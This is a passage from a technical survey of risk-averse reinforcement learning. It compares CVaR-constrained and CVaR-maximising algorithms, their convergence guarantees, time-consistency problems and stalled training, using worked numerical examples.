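| 4 | 0.1 | X in 1.7%, otherwise Z | 6.03 |
| 5 | 0 | always Z | 6.00 |

The best threshold is 4, but a search that starts at 0 and moves in small steps would stay at 0, because the return falls at first.

As with a CVaR floor on return, the set of safe policies is not convex. Always taking Z gives a CVaR of 4, and taking X in 5% of episodes and Y in the rest gives a CVaR of 5. But choosing between these two policies by a fair coin toss gives a CVaR of 5.5, which is over the budget.

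### Adjusting everything at once

Chow and colleagues designed their algorithms for problems that are too large for linear programs. In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014), Chow and Ghavamzadeh had already developed the approach for a single cost that appears in both the objective and the constraint. The later paper allows the constraint to have its own cost. In the simplest version, the agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy and then makes three updates:

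- **Threshold:** raise $s$ if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes cost at least $s$, and lower it if fewer do.
- **Policy:** make the actions of each episode more or less likely according to the episode's score, $R-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(C-s)^+$.
- **Multiplier:** raise $\lambda$ if $s$ plus $1/\alpha$ times the average excess is above $d$, and lower it otherwise.

The step sizes shrink at different rates, so the threshold changes fastest and the multiplier slowest. The policy then changes as if the threshold were always at the current VaR, and the multiplier changes as if the policy had already adapted to the multiplier's current value.

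Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability one to a local optimum. Their assumptions include a limit on episode length, a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters, and the existence of a policy that strictly satisfies the constraint. In the example with X and Y, the true optimum is such a local optimum. At $\lambda=0.03$ and $s=0$, no small change to the policy or the threshold improves the score, although switching to always taking X would.

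The method can fail if the agent starts by taking X more than 10% of the time. Above that share, the CVaR is 10 whatever the exact share, so taking X slightly less often lowers the return without reducing the penalty. An agent that follows the exact gradient would move towards always taking X and stay there, however high the multiplier. Chow and colleagues' algorithm doubles the cap on $\lambda$ whenever $\lambda$ reaches it, but no cap is high enough here. Random errors in the estimated threshold might move the agent away from always taking X, but this isn't guaranteed.

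Chow and colleagues also developed actor-critic versions, which update the policy after every step instead of after whole episodes. These use the augmented state and learn a value function for it. The convergence proof requires the value function's error to vanish. It also requires samples from the discounted distribution of states, which the agent does not get by simply running its policy. They list removing this second requirement as future work.

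*Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014) proposes a similar method for tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, and it also guarantees a local optimum. One variant uses importance sampling, which simulates high-cost episodes more often and corrects the estimates accordingly. Prashanth settles for a local optimum because finding a global one is intractable even when risk is measured by variance. When costs are small whole numbers, however, solving one linear program per threshold finds the global optimum.

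### Buying goods and placing advertisements

Chow and colleagues first tested their algorithms on a problem in which a buyer must buy an item within 20 steps. The price starts at 1, and at each step it either doubles, with probability 0.65, or halves. The buyer pays at most 5 for the item, and waiting costs 0.1 per step. The buyer minimises the mean discounted cost while keeping the CVaR of the same cost at or below 3, at $\alpha=0.05$. The results are averages over 10,000 simulated purchases after training.

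| Method | Mean cost | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint (two versions) | 1.33 and 1.34 | 2.15 and 2.21 |
| Actor-critic, at most 5% chance of a cost of 3 or more | 1.82 | 4.01 |

All the CVaR-constrained methods stayed well under the budget, which Chow and colleagues attribute to local optima. The policy-gradient buyer was so cautious that it paid about 2 nearly every time, on average 70% more than without the constraint. The actor-critic buyers paid only about 20% more. Their decisions could depend on their running cost, which may have helped, but the two kinds of method differ in other ways too. Limiting only a probability can leave the CVaR high. The buyer in the last row had a VaR of 2.3, well below 3, but a CVaR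 above 4.

Chow and colleagues suggest using the leftover budget by combining the cautious policy with the risk-neutral one. This works, but linear interpolation gives the wrong proportion. Always taking Y has a CVaR of 0 and always taking X has a CVaR of 10. With a budget of 5, the combined policy can take X at most 5% of the time, while interpolation would give 50%.

The other experiment used a simulator that Adobe built from a Fortune 50 company's website data. On each of a user's 15 visits, the agent chose one of four classes of advertisement and received a reward of 1 for a click. The goal was to maximise the mean number of clicks per user, discounted by 0.98 per visit, while keeping the lower-tail CVaR of clicks at or above 0.12. With the constraint, the policy-gradient method's CVaR rose from 0.037 to 0.126 and its mean fell from 0.396 to 0.287. The actor-critic method's CVaR rose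 from 0 to 0.137 and its mean fell from 0.581 to 0.253.

These figures cannot be averages over the worst 5% of users, although the paper's definitions imply that they are. A user who clicks once contributes at least 0.75, so with a mean of 0.287, more than 60% of users never click and the average over the worst 5% is 0. The figures do fit an average over the lowest 95% of users. If that is what they are, the unconstrained actor-critic agent got all its clicks from at most 5% of users, and the constraint made the agent spread its clicks across more users. That effect is real, but it is little evidence of protection against rare disasters.

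### Searching over thresholds separately

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) presents SRCPO, a method that optimises the policy and the threshold at separate levels. The inner level finds the best policy for each fixed threshold, and the outer level searches for the threshold whose policy has the highest return. SRCPO also covers the broader class of spectral risk measures, which average all quantiles with weights that never decrease as outcomes get worse. CVaR is the special case with zero weight outside the tail and constant weight inside it. SRCPO approximates other spectral measures with a weight that rises in steps, which requires one threshold per step.

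The inner level mainly raises the return when the current policy meets the constraint, and mainly lowers the excess cost when it doesn't. It does not rely on a multiplier that converges. Kim and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the best policy for the given threshold, assuming finitely many augmented states and actions, suitably shrinking step sizes, and a policy that meets the constraint by some margin.

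At the outer level, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over thresholds. It repeatedly shifts probability towards thresholds whose current policies have a high score, defined as the return minus a large penalty for any violation. With finitely many thresholds, all the probability ends up on the best ones. In the example with routes X, Y and Z, the algorithm would settle on a threshold of 4 even if 0 started with the highest probability, because it keeps comparing all the thresholds instead of only moving between neighbouring ones.

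Kim and colleagues believe this is the first algorithm with proven convergence to a global optimum for risk-constrained reinforcement learning. For a single CVaR constraint on a small problem, one could also try every threshold. The outer level is more useful with several constraints, because three constraints with 26 possible thresholds each give 17,576 combinations.

Kim and colleagues tested SRCPO on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on two-legged and four-legged walking robots, which had constraints on balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. At $\alpha=0.25$, with five random seeds per task, SRCPO earned the highest reward among the methods whose cost stayed within the limit. One other method earned more reward in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks but exceeded the cost limit. It estimates risk by averaging the CVaR from each state, which understates the CVaR of the whole episode.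 Kim and colleagues attribute SRCPO's results to its optimality guarantee, but the experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions because the tasks are continuous, the policies are neural networks and, for a fair comparison, the networks did not receive the running cost as input.

### Duality for risk at each step

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the multiplier but puts the threshold outside it. It also limits the CVaR of the cost of a single step, rather than of the total cost of an episode. The step is drawn at random from all the steps the agent takes, with earlier steps more likely because of discounting.

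This makes the problem much easier, because a single step's excess over the threshold depends only on the current state and action, so the agent needs no running total. But the one-step CVaR does not distinguish harm spread across many episodes from harm concentrated in a few. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, each violation costs 1, and costs are not discounted. One robot commits a violation at every step in 5% of episodes, and another commits five violations in every episode. At $\alpha=0.1$ the one-step CVaR is 0.5 for both, while the CVaR of episode cost is 50 for the first robot and 5 for the second.

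For a fixed threshold, the objective and constraints in Lee and colleagues' problem are linear in the visit frequencies, so they use Paternain and colleagues' argument to prove that the duality gap is zero if some policy strictly satisfies the constraints (Slater's condition). To extend this result to the full problem, where the threshold is also chosen, they assume that Slater's condition holds throughout some interval containing the best threshold. Choosing the threshold in this interval first, then the multiplier and then the policy gives the exact optimum. With neural-network policies, the error is proportional to the network's error in approximating arbitrary policies.

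With a safe option like Y, this assumption is mild. It holds for every threshold below the budget but fails at the budget, where the limit on mean excess is zero and leaves no slack. If route Z cost 5 instead of 4, the best threshold would be exactly 5 and the assumption would fail there, although the gap would still be zero for $\lambda$ of at least 0.04.

In practice, nobody knows the right interval in advance, so the algorithm adjusts the threshold and the multiplier in small steps. Before each step, a standard learning algorithm has to find a nearly optimal policy for the current values, which takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues prove convergence only to an approximately stationary threshold, which could be a poor one, such as 0 in the example with three routes.

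The method was tested on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with random noise added to the actions. Over the last ten evaluation episodes, the average cost was zero in every task, compared with 38 to 207 for an unconstrained agent. The reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in the button-pressing task and from 60.2 to 39.2 in the circling task, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in an object-pushing task. Ten episodes are far too few to measure the tail of the cost distribution, but the drop in average cost is clear.

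Lee and colleagues leave open whether full strong duality holds without conditions. It does not if "full" means that the threshold may adapt along with the policy. If the agent chooses between X and Y at every step, with the same returns and costs per step, the arithmetic is the same as before and the gap between 5.15 and 6.5 remains, apart from a constant factor for discounting. If the threshold is fixed first, strong duality needs no extra condition when there are finitely many states and actions, because the problem is then a linear program, which has no duality gap if at least one policy is feasible.

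### Penalties on the augmented state

A simpler approach fixes both the threshold and the penalty weight $\lambda$ by hand. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* sets the threshold to the cost limit and subtracts $\lambda$ times any excess from the reward. The penalties grow over time to cancel discounting, so a late excess counts as much as an early one. The result is an ordinary MDP on the augmented state, which standard algorithms can solve.

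The paper proves that the optimal policy is also optimal under a limit on the mean excess, and that this limit is at most

$$\frac{\Psi^*-\overline\Psi}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\Psi^*$ is the best return without any constraint, and $\overline\Psi$ is the best return if no episode may exceed the cost limit. The constraint that the paper calls a CVaR constraint is only the version with a fixed threshold. If the cost limit is $c$ and the mean excess is at most $\beta$, the CVaR is at most $c+\beta/\alpha$, which is above $c$ unless $\beta$ is zero. To keep the CVaR within a budget $d$, the designer has to set $c$ below $d$ and then find a suitable $\lambda$.

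The designer also cannot choose $\beta$ directly. With routes X and Y and a cost limit of 5, X has an excess of 5. The agent always takes X if $\lambda$ is below 0.6 and always takes Y if it is above, so the mean excess is either 5 or 0. The agent can reach the 5% mixture only when $\lambda$ is exactly 0.6 and the two routes tie.

Another version of the penalty applies to the entire cost of any episode that exceeds the limit. The paper gives a formula for a weight that guarantees the probability of such episodes stays below $\alpha$. In this example the formula gives 6, although any weight above 0.3 is enough. To avoid using too large a weight, the paper's modified deep Q-learning reduces $\lambda$ by 5%, down to a fixed minimum, whenever the highest cost in recent episodes is within the limit.

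### Guarantees while the agent is still learning

The results so far concern the policy at the end of training. An agent that learns in the real world also causes harm along the way. The closest guarantee for this case comes from Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, who use entropic risk instead of CVaR. Their agent maximises mean reward while keeping

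$$-\frac1\rho\log E\big[e^{-\rho G}\big]$$

above a floor, where $G$ is the total of a second signal for which higher is better, and $\rho>0$ sets the degree of caution. Entropic risk counts every outcome but gives exponentially more weight to bad ones. Like CVaR, it equals the maximum over a threshold of an ordinary expectation, so the same augmented state works.

Ghosh and Moharrami cap the multiplier at $K^{1/4}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes, because there may be a duality gap. They prove that, with high probability, both the total reward lost relative to the best safe policy and the total constraint violation grow no faster than $K^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. The bounds on the per-episode averages therefore shrink like $K^{-1/4}$, so halving them takes 16 times as many episodes. The bounds also contain the factor $(e^{\rho H}-1)/\rho$, where $H$ is the length of an episode,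 which is about 220,000 for $\rho=0.1$ and $H=100$.

The bound on violations allows safe episodes to offset unsafe ones. Suppose an agent with a tail budget of 5 alternates between always taking X and always taking Y. The CVaR of its policy alternates between 10 and 0 and averages exactly 5, so there is no violation by this measure, and its mean return is 6.5. But half of its episodes have a cost of 10, so the CVaR over all episodes is 10. Ghosh and Moharrami name a stricter measure that doesn't allow this offsetting as a goal for future work.

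Ghosh and Moharrami tested the algorithm on a five-by-five grid for 15,000 episodes, with $\rho$ at 0.01 or 0.0001. At these values, entropic risk is almost the same as the mean, so the tests are little evidence of how the algorithm handles risk aversion. With $\rho=0.0001$ and a floor of 2.2, the final policies reached 2.20 with a mean reward of 2.80. With a floor of 2.9, they reached only 2.80. Ghosh and Moharrami expect the analysis to extend to a CVaR constraint, but have not yet worked out the bounds.

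## How do the resulting policies behave during an episode?

The exact methods for both problems give the agent a running total of its reward under the CVaR objective and of its cost under the CVaR constraint. The agent can therefore act differently in the same environment state depending on how well the episode has gone so far.

### The last decision

Suppose an agent with a CVaR objective has a threshold of 10. At its last step, it can take a sure 3 or a gamble that yields 0 or 8 with equal probability. It picks the option with the smaller expected shortfall below 10.

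| Reward so far | Shortfall with the sure 3 | Expected shortfall with the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 12 | 11 | gamble |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | sure 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | indifferent |

At a total of −5, the threshold of 10 is out of reach, so every extra unit of reward reduces the shortfall by one unit. The agent is therefore risk-neutral and takes the gamble, which has the higher mean of 4. If the sure payment were 5, the agent would never prefer the gamble, whatever its total. At a total of 6, losing the gamble would leave the agent 4 short, while any winnings beyond a total of 10 would not reduce the shortfall further. The agent switches from the gamble to the sure payment at a total of 4.

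At a total of 12, neither option can bring the total below 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, and its choice depends on the algorithm. The risk-level method of Chow and colleagues assigns such lucky episodes a risk level of 0, so the agent guards against the worst possible outcome from then on. Rigter and colleagues consider this needlessly conservative, and their tie-breaking rule lets the agent maximise the expected return once the total can no longer fall into the tail.

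An agent with a CVaR constraint might have a threshold of 20 and a penalty for each unit of cost above it. The penalty per unit is $\lambda/\alpha$ in the penalised problem, so at $\alpha=0.1$ a penalty of 1 means $\lambda=0.1$. The agent's last decision is whether to take a shortcut that adds 3 to the reward and 10 to the cost.

| Cost so far | Added cost above 20 | Charge of 1 | Charge of 0.5 | Charge of 0.2 |
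|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | take | take | take |
| 15 | 5 | refuse | take | take |
| 25 | 10 | refuse | refuse | take |

With a charge of 1, the agent takes the shortcut at a running cost of 5, where it incurs no penalty, and refuses it at 15 and 25, where the penalties of 5 and 10 would exceed the reward of 3. With a charge between 0.3 and 0.6, it takes the shortcut and exceeds the threshold at 15 but refuses at 25, because half of the shortcut's cost fits under the threshold at 15. Below 0.3, it takes the shortcut at any running cost. The threshold is therefore not a hard limit on single episodes.

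An agent already over the threshold is still penalised for each further unit of harm. If the constraint limited only the probability of exceeding 20, an agent at 25 could cause more harm without further penalty. After a good start, an agent maximising the CVaR of return may have no incentive to gain more reward, while one with a bound on the CVaR of cost keeps pursuing reward and has more room to cause harm.

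### Plans that change midway

Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, call a sequence of decision problems time-consistent if the strategy that is optimal at the start remains optimal when the decision-maker re-solves the problem later. Neither CVaR problem is time-consistent if the agent re-solves it midway through the episode with the same $\alpha$.

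*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example of maximising the CVaR of return with $\alpha=0.1$. An agent receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise lands in a state B, where it can take 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the agent plans to gamble in B, because the episodes through B are the worst tenth and their average return is 0.7 with the gamble and 0 without it. Once the agent is in B, the gamble has a CVaR of −2, which is worse than the sure 0. An agent that re-solves the problem there abandons its plan, and its CVaR over all episodes drops from 0.7 to 0.

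The robot in the earlier constraint example makes a trip in only a quarter of episodes and otherwise stays in the depot. With a tail budget of 25, it can plan in advance to use the corridor on every trip. Once a trip comes up, the corridor has a CVaR of cost of 100, so if the robot re-solves the problem then, it uses the corridor on only a quarter of trips. Its mean return over all episodes falls from 2.5 to about 2.3.

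A problem can also break its CVaR limit at the start even though every later state meets it. Chow and Pavone (2015) describe such a case in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*. Suppose half of all episodes lead to a sure cost of 50, and the other half to a cost of 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. At $\alpha=0.1$, each branch has a CVaR of 50, but the CVaR from the start is 62.5, because the worst 10% of all episodes include every cost of 100 and the rest cost 50.

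*Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) traces the time inconsistency to the tower rule, by which averaging the conditional means of all later states gives the overall mean. The same rule does not generally hold for CVaR. To resolve this, the agent can either commit to the plan made at the start or use a conditional form of CVaR that is time-consistent.

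To commit to the plan, the agent only needs to keep its original threshold and running total. In the example with state B, any threshold between 1 and 2 is optimal at the start, and with any of them the gamble still has the smaller expected shortfall when the agent reaches B. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) similarly argues that a pension investor who re-optimises CVaR at each date keeps moving the threshold as wealth changes, whereas most investors would rather aim for a fixed minimum. The agent could also adjust $\alpha$ during the episode, as the risk-level method does, but *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that the right sequence of values is hard to derive. The static agent in that paper commits at the start instead.

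Keeping the original plan is sometimes unattractive. In Chow and Pavone's version of a known example, a person has a 10% chance of winning a lottery and wants to limit the probability of bankruptcy to at most 30%.

| Lottery | Choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win | save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose | squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose | save | 10 | 0.2 |

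The best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss, which gives a mean satisfaction of 14 and a 28% probability of bankruptcy. A winner who follows this plan is certain to go bankrupt, and this is permissible only because winning is rare. Chow and Pavone report saving in both cases as the solution, but that gives a mean satisfaction of only 12, and the better plan meets their limit.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, prove that such a plan remains optimal in later states if the limit there accounts for the slack used or left over elsewhere. They still see the example as evidence that the form of the constraint is wrong. A tail budget has the same weakness. With $\alpha=0.1$, $d=25$ and no other costs, a situation that arises in one episode in a thousand may cost up to 2,500. That may be acceptable if the aim is to limit a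 fleet's total harm, but protecting the people in that situation requires a separate limit there.

### Applying CVaR at every step

Nested CVaR avoids inconsistency by evaluating an episode from the end backwards. Writing $\rho$ for the CVaR given the current state, the agent maximises

$$\rho\big(r_0+\rho(r_1+\rho(r_2+\cdots))\big).$$

Nested risk has an ordinary Bellman equation, so the best action depends only on the current state, or on the state and time step if episodes have a fixed length. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) uses nested risk for this reason, but notes that it is more conservative.

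Nested CVaR can be extremely conservative. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) considers ten stages that each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At $\alpha=0.1$, nested CVaR values each stage at −1 and all ten at −10, which is the return from losing every stage, an outcome that occurs once in ten billion episodes. The static CVaR of the same ten stages is about 4.3, because many losses rarely occur in the same episode. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, also by Gagne and Dayan, the nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 5.

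Nested CVaR isn't always more cautious than static CVaR. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that it can also be too risky, and one of Gagne and Dayan's problems shows how. An agent earns a reward of 1 if it survives every step, with a 5% chance of dying at each. At $\alpha=0.1$ the nested measure raises that chance to 50%, so it values a three-step journey at 0.125. The agent actually dies in 14% of such journeys, so the worst tenth are all deaths and the static CVaR is 0.

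A nested value is therefore a poor measure of the tail of episode returns. It can differ even between policies with identical return distributions, because it depends on when uncertainty resolves. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two such policies with nested CVaRs of 0.33 and 0.36, though both have a static CVaR of 0.41. Entropic risk has a milder version of the problem. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) shows that static entropic risk obeys an exact recursion if the degree of caution shrinks by the discount factor at each step. The nested version keeps the degree of caution constant, so a risk-averse agent undervalues its future returns, and the worst-case gap between the nested and static values grows with the horizon.

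Gagne and Dayan compared the agents' behaviour in a small grid. Reaching the goal on the right gives a reward of 3, quitting on the left gives −2, and falling off the bottom into lava gives −15. Each move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At $\alpha=0.18$, the nested agent quits from the start. An agent that re-solves static CVaR at every step heads for the goal but turns back if it slips. An agent that keeps its original static plan continues towards the goal even from the bottom row, although it would quit if it had started there.

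The static plan was computed with the risk-level method that Hau and colleagues later proved unreliable, so it may not be exactly optimal. But its greater risk-taking after bad luck is consistent with the last-choice example, where the agent became risk-neutral far below its threshold. A designer may not want a robot to behave like this beside a lava pit, even if it improves the average of the worst episodes. After good luck, the agent becomes more cautious. In a second grid, the static agent passed closer to the lava early on and kept further away later.

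### Policies without memory

Most deep agents see only the current state, so they can't adapt to the running total unless the state happens to reveal it. In the first last-choice example, suppose the agent arrives with a total of −5 or 6, equally often. If it knows the total, it gambles at −5 and plays safe at 6, for an average shortfall of 6. Otherwise it must make the same choice in both cases, and either choice gives an average shortfall of 6.5. In the shortcut example with a charge of 1, suppose the cost so far is 5 or 15, equally often. An agent that knows the total takes the shortcut only at 5 and gains 1.5 on average, compared with at most 0.5 for an agent that doesn't know it and always takes the shortcut.

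Wang and colleagues tested this at $\alpha=0.25$ in a two-step problem much like the earlier one, where the agent should gamble only after a first reward of 0. That policy has a CVaR of 0.75, against 0.5 for the best policy without memory. Neural networks that received the running total as an input reached 0.75 with all three training methods, but from about 2,000 to 8,000 training steps they tended to be stuck at a policy that ignored the total.

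Ignoring the running total loses nothing if all the reward comes at the end of the episode, because the total never changes before the last decision. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) gives simplicity as a reason to learn memoryless policies despite the possible loss in other cases. An agent can instead learn from its entire history, but Wang and colleagues regard this as wasteful because one extra number is enough.

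### Keeping every episode within the budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, also add a number to the state, but for a stricter constraint: the cost of every episode, not just the average over the tail, must stay within $d$. The number is the remaining budget $z$, which starts at $d$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. They set it to 1 in their experiments, so $z$ is simply the unspent budget. Once $z$ falls below zero, every step incurs a fixed penalty $n$ in place of the ordinary reward. Since costs are never negative, an overspent budget cannot recover.

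The result is an ordinary MDP, with no multiplier or threshold to search for. Sootla and colleagues implement it as a wrapper around the environment, so any standard learning algorithm can run on it. They prove that its Bellman equation holds for any finite penalty $n$, and that the optimal values converge to those of the problem with an infinite penalty. Any policy with a finite value in the infinite-penalty problem stays within the budget with probability one.

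With a budget of 20 and a large penalty, a Sauté agent would take the shortcut at a running cost of 5 and refuse it at 15, like the CVaR-constrained agent with a charge of 1. At 25, the Sauté agent incurs the same penalty whatever it does, so unlike the CVaR-constrained agent, it has no reason to avoid another 10 units of harm. It would only prefer the episode to end sooner.

The agent also has to observe its remaining budget. When Sootla and colleagues hid it in a task of balancing a double pendulum, the agent left much of its budget unused and performed much worse. Hiding it mattered little when a single pendulum always started from nearly the same position, because the remaining budget at a given time step was then similar across episodes. Showing the budget also let them train one policy for starting budgets from 5 to 100, by drawing the starting budget at random from that range during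 training.

Unlike the two CVaR problems, the every-episode limit is time-consistent. Chong and colleagues note that a policy satisfies such a limit at the start if and only if it does so in every state it can reach. However, the limit can reduce the return or leave the problem with no solution. The delivery robot could never use the corridor, where a tenth of trips end in a collision, so its mean return would be 9 instead of the 9.25 that the tail budget allows. In the problem that prompted Chong and colleagues' paper, whatever the agent does, half of all runs enter a region where bad states occur 20% of the time, which is above the limit of 12.5%.

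## How do learning agents maximise the CVaR of return?

The exact methods for the CVaR objective fill in a table of states and running totals, which is impossible for a robot with a camera or a game with billions of positions. In such tasks the policy is usually a neural network or another function with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The agent estimates from its own episodes how a small change in $\theta$ would affect the CVaR of return, then changes $\theta$ in the direction that raises the CVaR.

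### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the formula that many of these agents use. Let $f_\theta$ be the density of the return and $\nu$ its VaR. The tail always has probability $\alpha$, and CVaR is the average over it:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} f_\theta(z)\,dz=\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac1\alpha\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} z\,f_\theta(z)\,dz .$$

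Changing $\theta$ changes the density and also moves $\nu$. Differentiating both equations gives

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\nu}\nabla f_\theta\,dz+f_\theta(\nu)\nabla\nu=0,\qquad \nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\Big[\int_{-\infty}^{\nu} z\,\nabla f_\theta\,dz+\nu f_\theta(\nu)\nabla\nu\Big].$$

Using the left equation to replace $f_\theta(\nu)\nabla\nu$ in the right one removes the unknown movement of the quantile:

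$$\nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_{-\infty}^{\nu}(z-\nu)\,\nabla f_\theta\,dz=E\big[(R-\nu)\,\nabla\log f_\theta(R)\;\big|\;R\le\nu\big].$$

The agent does not know the density of its return, but Tamar and colleagues prove that the formula also holds with the probability of the whole episode in place of $f_\theta$. Only the policy's part of that probability depends on $\theta$, so the gradient of its logarithm is the sum of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the steps of the episode. The agent therefore needs no model of the environment. Each update has four steps:

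1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy.
2. Sort the returns and take the one in position $\alpha N$ from the bottom, rounded up, as the estimated quantile $\hat\nu$.
3. For every episode with $R\le\hat\nu$, multiply $R-\hat\nu$ by the episode's sum of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Add up the results and divide by $\alpha N$.
4. Move $\theta$ a small step in that direction.

Suppose the three lowest returns in a batch of ten episodes are 2, 3 and 7, and $\alpha=0.3$. The estimated quantile is 7, and subtracting it from these returns gives the three episodes weights of −5, −4 and 0. The other seven episodes have no influence. Because no weight is ever positive, the update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, and other actions become more likely only because probabilities sum to one.

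Ordinary policy-gradient methods can subtract any constant from the return without biasing the gradient estimate, but here the constant has to be the VaR. If the agent applied the ordinary method to its worst episodes, the weights in this example would be 2, 3 and 7, and the agent would reinforce the actions that led to its worst results. Tamar and colleagues give a case in which the error of this estimate is arbitrarily large.

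The estimated quantile is slightly biased, and so is the gradient, by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The method still converges to a local optimum if the batches grow slowly during training. It needs only one learning rate, whereas the constrained algorithms of Chow and colleagues need separate rates for the threshold, the policy and the multiplier. With an added penalty, the same gradient can also be used when the CVaR must stay above a floor.

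Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris at $\alpha=0.05$ with 1,000 games per update. They awarded 1, 4, 8 and 16 points for clearing one to four lines at once, so that waiting to clear several lines together was rewarding but risky. The CVaR agent had a lower mean score but a better lower tail than an agent trained with an ordinary policy gradient from the same starting policy. The largest difference between them was that the CVaR agent avoided deep wells, which are narrow gaps that earn many points once filled but make the stack higher until then.

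### Why training can stall

At $\alpha=0.05$, the agent learns only from the worst 5% of its episodes and discards the rest. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) prove in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that if the agent could sample episodes directly from this tail, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most $\alpha$ times its former value, which would make up for the discarded data.

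A more serious problem is that the discarded episodes include all the successes. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to 32 in total. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a random payment averaging 32 points. The expected payment is only 6.4 points, less than the extra steps on the long path would lose, so the short path has the better mean return. But the worst 5% of short-path episodes are roughly the quarter of guarded episodes with the largest payments, which average about 76 points, so the long path has a much better CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$.

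An agent trained with the CVaR gradient never learned to take the long path. At first, about 70% of episodes reached the goal by the short path and 10% by the long one. The agent soon learned to avoid the guard, and the long path's share rose to as much as 50%. But the long-path episodes were never among the worst 5%, so they didn't affect the policy. Within about ten updates, the worst 5% in most batches were all episodes in which the agent wandered without reaching the guard or the goal, for a return of exactly −32. The estimated quantile was then also −32, so every weight $R-\hat\nu$ was zero and learning stopped. By the thirtieth batch, the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal in around 90% of episodes.

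The agent was right to prefer wandering over the short path, whose tail returns are far below −32. It was stuck because small improvements do not change the CVaR as long as more than 5% of episodes still score −32. The CVaR-constrained agent that took route X too often was stuck on the same kind of plateau.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that escape by luck is very unlikely. If the lowest fraction $\beta$ of returns are all equal, with $\beta>\alpha$, the probability that the estimated quantile rises above them in any of $n$ updates is at most

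$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.25$ and 400 episodes per batch, this probability is below one in ten million even for a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely because they make the quantile estimate more accurate. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy does not help in this maze, because that policy takes the short path.

Tamar and colleagues assume in their theory that returns are continuous, and they suggest adding a little smooth noise when rewards are discrete. In a flat tail, the noise would only make the gradient tiny instead of zero. They had no trouble with the discrete scores in Tetris, possibly because they began training with a policy that could already play.

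### Starting with a wide tail and practising on hard cases

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, combines two changes. First, the tail fraction starts at 1, so that the agent initially learns from all its episodes, and falls steadily to the target $\alpha$ over the first 80% of training. Second, a sampler makes difficult conditions more common. In the maze, it controls how often the guard appears and how much the guard demands, without information about what these numbers mean. After each batch, the sampler adjusts them to match the conditions in the worst episodes. It approaches the tail gradually and uses at least the worst fifth of its recent samples, so that it always has enough data. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original conditions, in case the dangers change as the agent improves. Weights on the other episodes correct for how much more common the sampler made their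 conditions.

In the maze, the agent learned the long path only with both the schedule and the sampler. With only the schedule, it saw its successes on the long path, but it learned the short path while the tail was still wide and had stopped trying the long path by the time the tail narrowed. With only the sampler, it was as blind to success as before. Greenberg and colleagues' explanation is that the schedule exposes the agent to good strategies while the sampler preserves its risk aversion. This explanation is incomplete, because exact correction weights would cancel the sampler's effect on the average early in training. They limited the weights to between 0.2 and 5, which may have contributed to the result, as may the larger number of encounters with the guard.

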